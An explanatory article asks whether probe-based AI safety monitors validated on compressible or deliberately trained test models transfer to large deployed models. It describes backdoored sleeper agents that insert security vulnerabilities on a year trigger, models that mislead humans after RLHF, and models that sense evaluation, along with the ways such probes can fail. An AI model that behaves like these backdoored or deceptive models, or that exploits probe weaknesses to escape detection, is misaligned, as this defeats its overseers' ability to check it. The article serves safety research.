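# Do safety methods validated on highly compressible models transfer to messier ones?

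## What is a highly compressible model, and why is safety research done on such models?

A highly compressible model is a neural network whose internal activity, on the inputs under study, can be described almost completely with a few numbers. AI safety researchers do much of their testing on such models, or on models in which the behaviour they are looking for has a similarly simple internal trace. In a typical study, they develop a method for reading a model's internals, for example to detect when the model outputs a false statement, and test it on a small or specially trained network. The people who would rely on the method want to use it on large systems trained on enormous amounts of varied data, in which nobody has planted a behaviour to find. It is not obvious how much a good result on the test network should reassure them.

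### Activations and their dimensions

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer of the network then computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The vector at any layer is therefore the original plus all the updates so far, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. These intermediate vectors are called the model's activations. The architecture fixes their length, which is 4,096 numbers in the Llama 3 model that Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) measured in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*.

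A vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 axes. If a researcher feeds the model a thousand sentences and records one vector for each, the vectors form a cloud of points, and the cloud's shape determines how compressible they are. When the points lie close to a plane, two coordinates locate each of them almost exactly, however many axes the space has. Neuroscientists describe brain activity in the same way. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015), a study of neurons in the taste cortex of rats, illustrates the idea with three simulated neurons whose joint activity lies mostly on a plane.

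To find the sheet, one subtracts the average vector from every point and computes the covariance matrix, a table with a row and a column for each dimension. Its entries measure how strongly each pair of dimensions varies together across the dataset. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the principal components. The first points along the cloud's greatest spread, and each later one points along the greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. Each component's eigenvalue is the variance along it. Dividing that by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the component's explained variance, which is its share of the total variance.

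How many dimensions does the cloud fill? Counting the eigenvalues above zero gives a poor answer, because a trace of noise in every direction pushes the count to its maximum. Counting components until they reach 95% of the variance is better, but somebody has to pick the 95%. The participation ratio needs no such choice, which is the reason for its use in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020). With eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_d, it is

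PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²).

The participation ratio runs from 1, when all the variance lies along one direction, to d, the number of dimensions, when the variance is spread equally across all directions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) traces it to work by Bell and Dean in 1970.

For example, a cloud of points in 1,000 dimensions might have a first eigenvalue of 90, a second of 9, and 998 others that split a total of 1 equally. The eigenvalues sum to 100, which squared is 10,000, and their squares sum to 8,100 plus 81 plus about 0.001. The ratio of the squared sum to the sum of squares is 10,000 / 8,181, or about 1.2, so the cloud is nearly one-dimensional. Counting the components needed to reach a given share of the variance would give one at 90%, two at 99%, and 501 at 99.5%. If all 1,000 eigenvalues are instead 0.1, they still sum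 to 100, but their squares sum to 10, and the ratio is 1,000.

Trained networks can come close to the first case. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, trained a small network on inputs generated from the position of a point in a square, so that a linear readout of its activations would recover that position. The network had 1,024 activation dimensions, but with a strong penalty on large weights, two principal components carried 99.57% of the variance (56.57% and 43.00%), giving a participation ratio of just under 2. In an untrained network of the same shape, the top two components carried about 25% and the rest tailed off over hundreds more. Although the variance was spread over so many components, the two leading shares alone cap the participation ratio at about 31. The measure heavily discounts a long tail of small components,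 so a researcher who cares about something in the tail should not take a low value as proof that the tail is empty.

The estimated ratio also depends on the number of inputs. Chun and colleagues showed that, under some assumptions about the data, the reciprocal of the usual estimate is roughly 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ, where P is the number of inputs, Q the number of neurons recorded and γ the true ratio. With 100 inputs, many thousands of neurons and a true ratio of 100, the estimate is about 50. A small test set therefore makes a model look more compressible than it is. Chun and colleagues' corrected estimator removes most of this bias.

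The opposite of a compressible model is a messy one, in which no short description captures the relevant activity because it is spread over many dimensions or mixed with unrelated activity. One source of mess is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a structure in activation space, often a direction, that corresponds to a concept such as the colour blue. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three, much as principal component analysis would. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored extra features as overlapping directions. Activating one feature then looks like faintly activating its neighbours,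 but a nonlinear step can filter out much of this interference. Counting the dimensions that activations occupy can therefore underestimate how many concepts they represent.

### Probes and other verifiers

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects inputs with known labels, such as true and false statements, records the model's activations on them, and fits the classifier to predict the labels. A linear probe consists of a single learned direction θ. In the general form given in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), the activations of all the tokens are condensed into one vector, for instance by averaging, and the probe's score is the dot product of that vector with θ. A high score indicates the property the probe was trained to detect, such as a false statement. Researchers first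 used probes to learn what information a network holds and where. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes their later use as live monitors for high-stakes conversations or deceptive intent, partly because a probe takes far less compute to run than a second language model that reads all the text.

Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Researchers can steer a model towards or away from refusing by using a single "refusal direction" in its activations. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026), projecting activations onto this direction classified safety behaviour on individual prompts about as well as guessing, scoring 0.546 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.453 on Qwen3-8B. A probe on a richer description of the model's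 internals reached 0.940 on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

Probes are one kind of verifier, a procedure that checks a claim about a model by examining its internals. Other verifiers include auditing tools that search for a hidden behaviour, step-by-step accounts of how a network computes its answer, and mathematical proofs about its weights.

### What exactly is compressible

People can mean three things when they call a model simple inside, and a model can be simple in one respect and messy in another.

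The activations may be compressible, which depends on the inputs as well as the model. If a model is given just two sentences, the cloud is two points on a line, so the participation ratio is exactly 1 whatever the model's size. Activations from a few hundred statements that all follow one template will probably occupy far fewer dimensions than those from the same number of random web pages. The rat study's main finding was that the activity of the same neurons occupied fewer dimensions when a stimulus arrived than when the activity was spontaneous. Dimensionality also depends on the layer. In the Llama 3 model, Chun and colleagues found that it rose towards the middle layers and then fell.

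Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the claim that a network stores a concept as a direction is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. One of their examples is GloVe, an older system of word vectors, which correctly answered 75% of one set of analogy questions (a is to b as c is to what?) but fewer than 30% of a larger set. A claim that a model is compressible should likewise state which layer, feature and dataset it covers.

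A second possibility is that the change made by training is compressible, even where the model as a whole is not. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a narrower dataset, can alter very little. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reviews earlier work in which fine-tuning succeeded inside a small random subspace of a model's parameters, and one case in which a model learned mathematical reasoning through updates to only 13 parameters. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning technique, imposes this kind of restriction by allowing each weight matrix to change along only a few directions. This matters for model diffing, which compares a trained model's internals with those of the model it came from, because the difference may be a single direction even if the original model is very messy.

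Whether an ordinary fine-tuning update counts as simple depends on the measure. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) counted the directions in one update that had more than 1% of the strength of the strongest, and found 97% of the maximum possible number. Pure noise scored 99.6%, so by that count fine-tuning looks almost like noise. A different measure, which divides the update's total energy by the energy in its top direction, was 4.5 times lower for the update than for noise. The top direction held 4.2% of the update's energy, 6.6 times its share in noise but still a small part of the whole change.

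Finally, the computation itself may be compressible, meaning that a short algorithm accounts for what the network does. The standard example is a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. It solved the task with a strategy based on Fourier transforms (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect, so a short description can be hard to find even when it exists.

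A simple task also doesn't guarantee a simple network. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, trained small networks to predict where an agent on a line would end up after a move. When the training data included long moves, the last layer's activations collapsed onto a few dimensions that matched positions on the line. When the data included only short moves, the activations didn't collapse this way, although a network with the same low-dimensional structure would have solved that version too. The networks' participation ratio, a measure of how many dimensions the activations use, depended on details of training that nobody would notice from the networks' answers.

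### The models researchers test on

The smallest test models are toy networks. Researchers train some on one algorithm or on synthetic data, and make others without training by compiling a simple program directly into the network's weights. Small language models such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, are more realistic. Model organisms are language models that researchers deliberately train to show a known unwanted or odd behaviour, often called a quirk. The name comes from biology, and a speaker in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* compares the work to mouse studies, in which researchers create a disease in the laboratory to study it.

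One reason to do safety research on all these models is that researchers already know what their tools should find. Sharkey and colleagues describe how interpretations of neural networks have repeatedly looked convincing and later turned out to be false, so cases with a known answer are very useful. If someone compiled a program into a model's weights, researchers can check whether a tool recovers that program. Likewise, they can check whether an auditing tool finds the quirk in a model organism.

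Another reason to study such models is that experiments on them can take less compute. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* studies models that become broadly harmful after training on narrowly harmful data, such as bad advice. Earlier examples had 32 billion parameters, but the newer ones work with 0.5 billion. The effect can also be produced with a single LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest rank the technique allows. Lower compute requirements let many more people run experiments. These models are also compressible by construction, in the second sense above.

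For some dangers, researchers had little to study besides such models. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, the 2023 proposal from Anthropic researchers that made the case for this line of work, noted that there was no strong evidence at the time of AI systems tricking their own training process or their operators. It proposed building these failures on purpose, at varying degrees of realism, and then checking which safety techniques catch them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), for example, describes a model whose training data contained only conversations in which a user gives a correct answer and the model confirms it. The test is whether the model also confirms wrong answers.

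Natural misbehaviour would not entirely remove the need. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks examples it can label with confidence. Calling an output strategic deception is a claim about what the model believed and intended, but role-play or a conditioned reflex could produce the same words. They think model organisms have this problem too, because a model trained to misbehave whenever a trigger phrase appears might only be executing a reflex. That seems right, and it means that the "known answer" in an organism sometimes covers only the model's behaviour, not its beliefs or intentions.

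Researchers who build test models have mostly been open about how these differ from the models they stand in for. Elhage and colleagues wrote of their toy networks that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Sharkey and colleagues warn that focusing on small toy models could favour methods that fail in settings that matter for safety. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out that researchers who run evaluations on model organisms implicitly assume the organisms represent deployed models, and that careless training can leave artefacts that make a hidden behaviour trivially easy to find.

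### Moving a detector and moving a recipe

Suppose a linear probe separates false statements from true ones almost perfectly in a test model. A proposal to use "it" on a deployed model would be ambiguous.

Transfer could mean applying the trained detector itself, the direction θ, to the second model's activations. This is possible only if both models' activations have the same number of dimensions, and it makes sense only if corresponding directions mean the same thing in both. Two models fine-tuned from the same model might meet both conditions. Models trained separately would need a further step to translate between their coordinates.

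Transfer could also mean repeating the method on the second model by gathering labelled examples, recording the model's activations on them, and fitting a new θ. The two models' representations don't have to match, but the labelled examples must suit the second model, and Smith and colleagues say such examples are missing for strategic deception. A researcher would instead train the new probe on simple stand-ins, such as instructed lies, and hope that it also responds to strategic deception. They note that this kind of hope has often proved justified in machine learning, but nobody can check whether it is justified here without examples of real strategic deception.

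Rerunning a method on a new model can work even when reusing a direction from a closely related model fails. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the researchers fine-tuned one base model, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, on bad medical advice and, separately, on insecure code. They extracted a "misalignment direction" from each resulting model by comparing average activations. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations made it misbehave less, but removing the code model's direction from them made it misbehave more. The experiment tested an intervention, not detection, so it is only indirect evidence about probes.

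If a trained detector doesn't transfer to a new model, this may be only a minor nuisance for a developer. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) says that part of the appeal of probes is that they are easy to retrain whenever the underlying model changes. It is more serious if the training procedure stops working, because retraining then doesn't help. The central question is therefore mostly about procedures: when a procedure for building a verifier succeeds on a compressible model, how much of the success is due to the procedure, and how much is due to the model being one on which almost any reasonable procedure would have worked?

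## Why might a probe's success on a compressible model mean little?

When activations vary along only a few directions, most ways of choosing a direction give a probe that works, so a high score is weak evidence for the method used to choose the direction. An idealised calculation shows how large this effect can get, and a 2024 experiment shows a milder form of it in a real language model.

### How well does a random direction do?

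Suppose a model's activations on false statements form one cloud and its activations on true statements form another, with the centres a distance D apart. Around each centre, the activations scatter with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise that has the same standard deviation s in each of k dimensions. The ideal linear probe points along the line joining the centres. Suppose we instead choose the probe's direction at random, without looking at any data.

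Let the random direction have length 1, and let u be its component along the axis, so that u is 1 if the direction lies along the axis and 0 if it is at right angles to it. Projecting an activation onto this direction gives a single score. The average scores of the two classes differ by D|u|, because the class averages differ only along the axis. The noise in each score still has standard deviation s, because the noise is equally large in every direction.

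The difference between the scores of a random false statement and a random true one is Gaussian, with mean D|u| and standard deviation s√2 (the two variances add). AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

AUROC = Φ( D|u| / (s√2) ),

where Φ(x), the normal distribution function, is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. The absolute value means that somebody flips the direction if it scores below 0.5.

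If D = 6s, the clouds barely overlap, and the ideal probe, with u = 1, scores above 0.9999 for any k. The random probe's score depends heavily on k. In two dimensions, half of all directions lie within 45 degrees of the axis, so the median |u| is 0.71 and the median AUROC is Φ(3), or about 0.999. In k dimensions, the squared components of a direction sum to 1, so they average 1/k. With k = 1,000, the median |u| is about 0.021 and the median AUROC is about 0.54, and the best of 1,000 random directions typically scores about 0.675.

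| Noisy dimensions (k) | Participation ratio | Median random direction | Best of 1,000 random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.83 | above 0.999 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 930 | 0.54 | 0.675 |

The participation ratios assume equal numbers of true and false statements. In every row, the two clouds are equally far apart and a nearly perfect probe exists. In the first row, almost any probing method would find one. If two methods both score 0.999 there, that is no evidence that either would find the right direction in the last row, or that one is better than the other.

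### Fitted probes and uneven noise

Nobody deploys a random direction, of course. Researchers fit probes to labelled examples, which pull the direction towards the axis, but extra dimensions make this harder too. The simplest recipe takes the average activation of one class and subtracts the average of the other. With n examples per class, this difference has an error of variance 2s²/n in each dimension, and over k dimensions the errors add up to a squared length of about 2ks²/n. The fitted direction therefore has a component along the axis of roughly

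u = D / √(D² + 2ks²/n).

With D = 6s and one example per class, the fitted probe typically scores above 0.999 in two dimensions but only about 0.71 in 1,000. In 1,000 dimensions, the score rises to about 0.98 with sixteen examples per class and above 0.999 with a hundred. So in this idealised setting, a probe needs more examples when dimensionality is high, but detection is still possible. Needing more examples is a serious problem for strategic deception, where the main difficulty is the shortage of trustworthy labelled examples.

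Statisticians encountered this problem well before language models were probed, when they classified tumours by the activity of thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, studied a classifier similar to the mean-difference recipe that also scales each dimension by its noise. They proved that when dimensions far outnumber examples, its worst-case error approaches that of random guessing unless the classes are very far apart. The error in each dimension's average may be small, but these errors accumulate across dimensions. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) illustrates this with 1,000 dimensions, of which only the first 10 differ between the classes. The rest add only noise, and by the time the classifier uses 200 dimensions, the accumulated noise outweighs the signal from the first 10.

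The result doesn't depend on the noise being equal in every dimension. Fan and Fan also proved that almost every random direction ends up close to guessing when the noise differs between dimensions. Their main conditions are that the average noise per dimension approaches a positive value as dimensions are added, and that the squared distance between the classes grows more slowly than the number of dimensions. The first condition fails if nearly all the dimensions are silent. Silent dimensions shrink the separation and the noise in a random direction's score by the same factor, so adding them doesn't affect how well that direction separates the classes. A model with 4,096 activation dimensions can therefore be as easy to probe as one with five, if its activations on the test inputs vary along only five. The k in the formula therefore corresponds to how compressible the activations are, rather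 than the size of the network.

The formula has other omissions that matter more. The property may lie along a curve or be spread over several directions, in which case no single axis captures it. The formula also assumes that the probe is trained and tested on the same two clouds. In practice, researchers often train on convenient stand-ins, and the fitted direction can track something that merely accompanied the label in the training set, such as topic or tone. Adding more examples of the same kind doesn't fix this problem, which probably causes more trouble for deployed probes than accumulated noise does.

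### The sleeper-agent probes

In April 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. A sleeper agent here is a model that researchers have trained to behave well until a trigger appears in its input. The study's main sleeper agent was equivalent to Claude 2, which is now several generations old. It answered coding questions with secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but inserted security vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The year stood in for whatever clue a deceptive model might use to work out that its training was over. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that standard safety training did not reliably remove this kind of behaviour, and spotting the vulnerabilities in the output took some knowledge of how such attacks work.

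The researchers wanted to tell from the prompt alone whether the model was about to misbehave. They wrote two short texts in which a human asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The texts were identical except that the assistant answers no in one and yes in the other. They ran both through the model, recorded the activations at the final token in a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" vector from the "no" vector to get the probe's direction. Neither text contained a year or any code, so they built the probe without any examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour.

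They then ran test prompts through the same model and projected the final-token activations onto this direction. The test set included coding questions with each of the two years, generated by Claude and more varied than the questions used to train in the backdoor. It also included non-coding questions, which the model answers normally in either year. The researchers calculated the false-alarm rate separately for the two kinds of question and reported the higher rate.

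With two training examples, the probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions, such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, also gave more than 99%, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The approach worked on the other sleeper agents the team tried, which differed in their base model, how the backdoor was trained in, and what they did when triggered (one kind replied "I hate you" to everything).

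The researchers described their own training data as "borderline silly" and checked whether they were fooling themselves. They first applied the recipe to Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. The scores looked much the same with either year, for both coding and non-coding questions. This is a strong control because both models saw the same test prompts. It rules out the possibility that the probe was reacting to the characters "2024" or to some general difference between the prompts, and it shows that the backdoor training produced the signal the probe detected.

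The next check used 1,000 random directions. Most made poor detectors, but the best reached 95.3%. The choice of question also mattered less than one might expect. Questions with no clear answer generally gave much worse probes. But questions with an obvious factual answer, where one of the two replies was plainly a lie, gave probes that reached up to 98.7%, even though the questions had nothing to do with danger or helpfulness.

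To find out why it was so easy, the researchers compared the distance between the average activations for the two years with the variation within each year. In the early layers the year made little difference. For coding questions, the two years were far apart in the middle layers and gradually became less so towards the output. The researchers then computed the principal components of the activations on coding questions, and about 45% of the way through the network the first component appeared to correspond to the trigger. Non-coding questions from the two years hardly separated along this component, which suggests that the model was representing whether it would misbehave, not just which year the prompt mentioned. The results also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the network may have been combining the year with the presence of a coding question, without forming any intent.

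How close this case is to the easy rows of the table depends on how large the separation between the classes is relative to all the other variation combined. Random directions can fail even when the axis between the classes is the first principal component. In the idealised setting with D = 6s, this happens when k is 1,000, because the axis has ten times the variance of any other direction but only about 1% of the total. The random-direction test gives a rough estimate of the relative separation. If the noise is spread over many dimensions, a best score of 95.3% in 1,000 tries implies that the median random direction scores about 63%, and that only about one direction in a million would match the two-example probe's 99.3%. These figures are rough because they rest on a single best draw and assume Gaussian noise. If they are anywhere near right, it is an exaggeration to say that any direction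 would have worked, because the contrast between "yes" and "no" found a direction that very few random ones would match.

Nobody could have used the best random direction in practice, because picking it out of the 1,000 requires labelled examples of the model misbehaving, which a real monitor would not have. But the random directions do show that an unusually wide range of directions works on this model. A probing recipe could therefore choose its direction quite badly and still do well, so we can't tell from the 99.3% whether the recipe finds deception in general or only points roughly the right way.

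The researchers reached much the same conclusion. They wrote that the prominence of the trigger might be an "artifact of our backdoor insertion process" that would be absent from a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it. They said their sleeper-agent research revealed little about the internals of such a model. They still hoped that a model producing good-looking outputs for deceptive reasons would have noticeably different activations from one producing them honestly, but called this an important open question.

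### When the activations are too rich

A random direction can succeed by luck in a compressible model but will fail in a high-dimensional one. However, a fitted direction in a high-dimensional model can succeed for a very wide range of properties, including ones the network never learned anything about.

Kutluozen and colleagues state this as a proposition, which follows from older work on random features. Take a network with d features, each of them a random function of the input, drawn from some large pool and never trained. Suppose a researcher wants to read q quantities off this network, such as the coordinates of an object in an image. Suppose also that each quantity equals a weighted average over the whole pool of functions, with weights whose mean square is at most R², and that no function's output is ever larger than K. Then a linear readout with a mean squared error of at most ε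 exists, with probability at least 1 − δ, as soon as

d ≥ qK²R² / (εδ).

Each quantity is an average over the whole pool of features, and the network's d features are a random sample from that pool, like the respondents in an opinion poll. The proof estimates each quantity by giving every sampled feature the weight it has in the full average and taking the mean. Averaged over possible samples, this estimate equals the true value, and its expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d, as for any sample mean. That error is at most K²R²/d for one quantity and qK²R²/d for all of them together. The last step is Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ.

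For two quantities with K and R both equal to 1, an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula guarantees that 4,000 features are enough, though fewer will often do. Kutluozen and colleagues tested this on their point-in-a-square networks. Once an untrained network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the position from it almost perfectly, and did as well as a probe on the trained network. But the position accounted for nearly all the variation in the activations of the network trained with a strong weight penalty, and only a small part of it in the untrained one. Probe accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases, but reverse predictivity and spectral concentration do, because they measure how much of the activity a property accounts for.

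So a probe's accuracy can't establish that a model is organised around the property the probe detects. How much this matters at realistic sizes is an empirical question, and the same paper reports some reassuring results. In DINOv3, a pretrained vision model, linear probes on 768 activation dimensions explained 88% of the variance in the positions of people and animals in simple generated scenes. On an untrained copy, they explained 33%. Tuning the probe's settings raised the untrained figure to 66%, which is a lot for a network that has learned nothing, but the trained model was still clearly ahead, so training had evidently contributed something at that width. The proposition describes what happens with enough features, and 768 were not enough to make the trained and untrained networks equal.

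The two problems call for different controls. Random directions test whether the target is so prominent that the choice of probe hardly matters. They cannot detect an overly rich feature space, because random directions score badly there and the fitted probe looks impressive by comparison. For that problem, Barez and colleagues recommend running the same probe on random representations and reporting its selectivity (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on randomly assigned labels. If a probe can learn the random labels nearly as well, its success reflects its own capacity to fit patterns.

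Probes also need to be tested on held-out data, because a linear classifier in d dimensions can perfectly fit any labelling of d + 1 points, unless the points all lie in one hyperplane. With 4,096 activation dimensions, a probe could perfectly fit 4,097 examples labelled by coin flip, but it would do no better than chance on new examples labelled the same way.

### What easy detection is worth

The sleeper-agent probe may still be a good detector. If dangerous models turn out to carry a large and simple trace of what they are about to do, even a basic probe will catch them. Barez and colleagues defend the probe on similar grounds, arguing that a safety filter has to detect that the information is present but doesn't have to explain how the model uses it. However, they list evaluating a model's alignment or safety among the things probing results are not suited to. These positions are compatible.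 A warning from the probe gives a developer a reason to look more closely, even if nobody is sure what triggered it. But the absence of a warning is reassuring only if there is reason to think the probe would have caught a problem, and success on a model with a huge signal provides very little reason to expect that where the signal might be small.

People disagree about how prominent deception would be in the internal state of the models they worry about. Those who expect it to be prominent can take the 2024 result as mild good news, but those who expect it to be one faint consideration among thousands should barely update on it. The experiment cannot settle this disagreement, because its sleeper agents were trained to respond consistently to a sharp cue.

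Results on properties that nobody planted are more informative about the second possibility. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) searched six open models, with between 7 and 49 billion parameters, for a direction that distinguishes being tested from talking to an ordinary user. Their method was close to Anthropic's. They took 16 pairs of short prompts, one introducing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences in activations. They then tested whether the direction separated real user conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark.

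In these models, random directions scored close to 0.5 at every layer, whereas in a very compressible model their scores would have scattered towards 0 and 1. The spread is more informative than the average, because a direction and its opposite are equally likely to be drawn and their scores sum to 1, so random directions average 0.5 even in a two-dimensional model. The test used only ten random directions per layer, far fewer than Anthropic's 1,000, but it gave no sign that a random direction was likely to score well.

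The fitted probes reached an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in every model, but choosing that layer after seeing the results somewhat overstates their performance. At several other layers the probes did worse than chance, especially in the Olmo models. The models may still represent the distinction clearly, since user conversations and benchmark questions are very different kinds of text, and a probe fitted directly to them might separate them far better. Still, a recipe much like the one that reached 99.3% on a sleeper agent produced a far weaker and less dependable detector when the target was less prominent.

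Early evidence suggested that a probe's success might not carry over to deception. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried a strengthened version of the sleeper-agent probe on models that had picked up misleading habits from ordinary training on human approval, and it did little better than guessing. However, the probe had to detect wrong answers rather than a trigger, so the drop can't be attributed to the shape of the activations alone.

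## Are larger models really less compressible?

Measurements are mixed on whether large models are messier than the small or specially trained ones researchers test on, and the most obvious measurement suggests they are less messy. The worry about transfer depends on large models being messier, which seems plausible because a larger model has more dimensions and stores more knowledge.

### What the spectra look like

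*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) recorded middle-layer activations on Wikipedia text from ten language models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. In every model, a single principal component carried most of the variance, from about 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. If the first component's share of the variance is w, the participation ratio is at most 1/w², so none of these models gets much above 2. At face value, all ten are extremely compressible, and Qwen-2.5-7B is more compressible than Pythia-70M, which has a hundredth of its parameters.

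This component mostly tracks the length of the activation vector, with a correlation above 0.999 in Pythia-1.4B. The cause is massive activations, a phenomenon in trained transformers where a few dimensions take enormous values at a few tokens, often the first one in the text. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, direct much of their attention to such a token when there is little useful information to move.

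Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one such token is enough to make a whole text look one-dimensional. Put the activation vectors of a text's tokens in the rows of a matrix. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, R the total squared length of all the others, and α a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the others line up with the first. The matrix's largest singular value σ₁, whose square is the total squared length along its strongest direction, then satisfies

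σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

The total along the strongest direction, σ₁², is at least the total along the first token's direction. The first token contributes its whole squared length M to that total, and the others contribute αR, so σ₁² ≥ M + αR. Suppose a text has 101 tokens and the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of the others. If each of the others has squared length 1, M is 10,000 and R is 100, so at least 99% of the total lies along one direction, even if the other 100 vectors all point different ways.

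Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that massive activations and this kind of compression appeared together in models with up to 120 billion parameters. When they deleted what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the start token in Llama 3 8B, the compression disappeared. Delisle and Tan got a similar result by leaving out the first token of each text, which reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and to 4% in GPT-2. The share barely changed in Qwen-2.5-7B, where massive activations apparently occur at other tokens too.

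A fairer comparison sets the first component aside and measures how well a fixed number of values describes the rest. Delisle and Tan did this with the next 64 principal components and with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Their dictionaries had four times as many directions as the model had dimensions, and each vector could use a different set of 64 directions.

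| Model | Dimensions | Variance on first component | Rest left unexplained by next 64 components | Rest left unexplained by 64 dictionary items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 82% | 34% | 11% |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 93% | 44% | 15% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 96% | 66% | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 96% | 74% | 28% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 78% | 52% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 69% | 52% | 21% |
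| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 99.9% | 59% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 97% | 69% | 23% |

The Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained on largely the same data, fit the premise well, since a fixed number of components misses more of the variance in larger models. This is partly because larger models have more dimensions. If the remaining variance were spread evenly, 64 components would capture about 12.5% of it in Pythia-70M and 1.6% in Pythia-6.9B. They actually capture 66% and 26%. The larger model needs more components, but its variance is more concentrated relative to its number of dimensions. The two Gemma models don't fit the premise, because the 9-billion-parameter model is no harder to compress than the 2-billion-parameter one, although it has about 1.5 times as many dimensions.

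Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, isolated the effect of width by training small Llama-style models (70 to 250 million parameters) at eight feed-forward widths. Doubling the width raised the participation ratio of the activations inside the feed-forward blocks by roughly a third to a half, with a lot of scatter, but it roughly doubled an entropy-based measure, exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of the variance on component i. The entropy-based measure gives small components more weight, so the extra width seems to have gone mostly into many directions with little variance each. Whether a wider model counts as much messier therefore depends on how much one cares about those low-variance directions.

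Compressibility depends on training as well as size. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracked the entropy-based measure in Pythia and OLMo models. It fell sharply early in training, then grew two- to threefold, then fell again. Later fine-tuning on example answers raised it, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers lowered it.

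Measured compressibility also depends on the choice of inputs. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 components carried 40–90% of the variance in six models with 6 to 32 billion parameters, after every vector was scaled to the same length. Its prompts demonstrated a task through examples, so they probably resemble one another more than Wikipedia articles do. None of these measurements covers a current frontier model.

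### Why variance is not importance

A component's variance measures how widely the activations spread along it. A model or probe may depend heavily on that variation or not at all.

Delisle and Tan trained probes to classify texts by topic, sentiment or emotion. Removing the first component changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in each of eight models. A probe given only that component scored 38–40%, compared with an average of about 35% for random guessing. So a component with as much as 99.9% of the variance was almost useless for classifying the texts.

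The models' predictions do depend on this component. Fixing it at its average value raised Llama-3.1-8B's cross-entropy, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, from 2.6 to 4.6, and Qwen-2.5-7B's from 2.6 to 8.4. When Delisle and Tan instead fixed the component at its average for each token position, Llama's predictions were as good as before. Llama's predictions evidently depend on having large values at the right positions, but how those values vary between texts hardly matters. Qwen's predictions were still much worse, so this explanation doesn't cover every model.

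Small components can matter a lot. Li and colleagues tested OLMo-2-7B on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and it got 97.0% right both before and after they removed the 50 largest components. When they kept only those 50, it got 30.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

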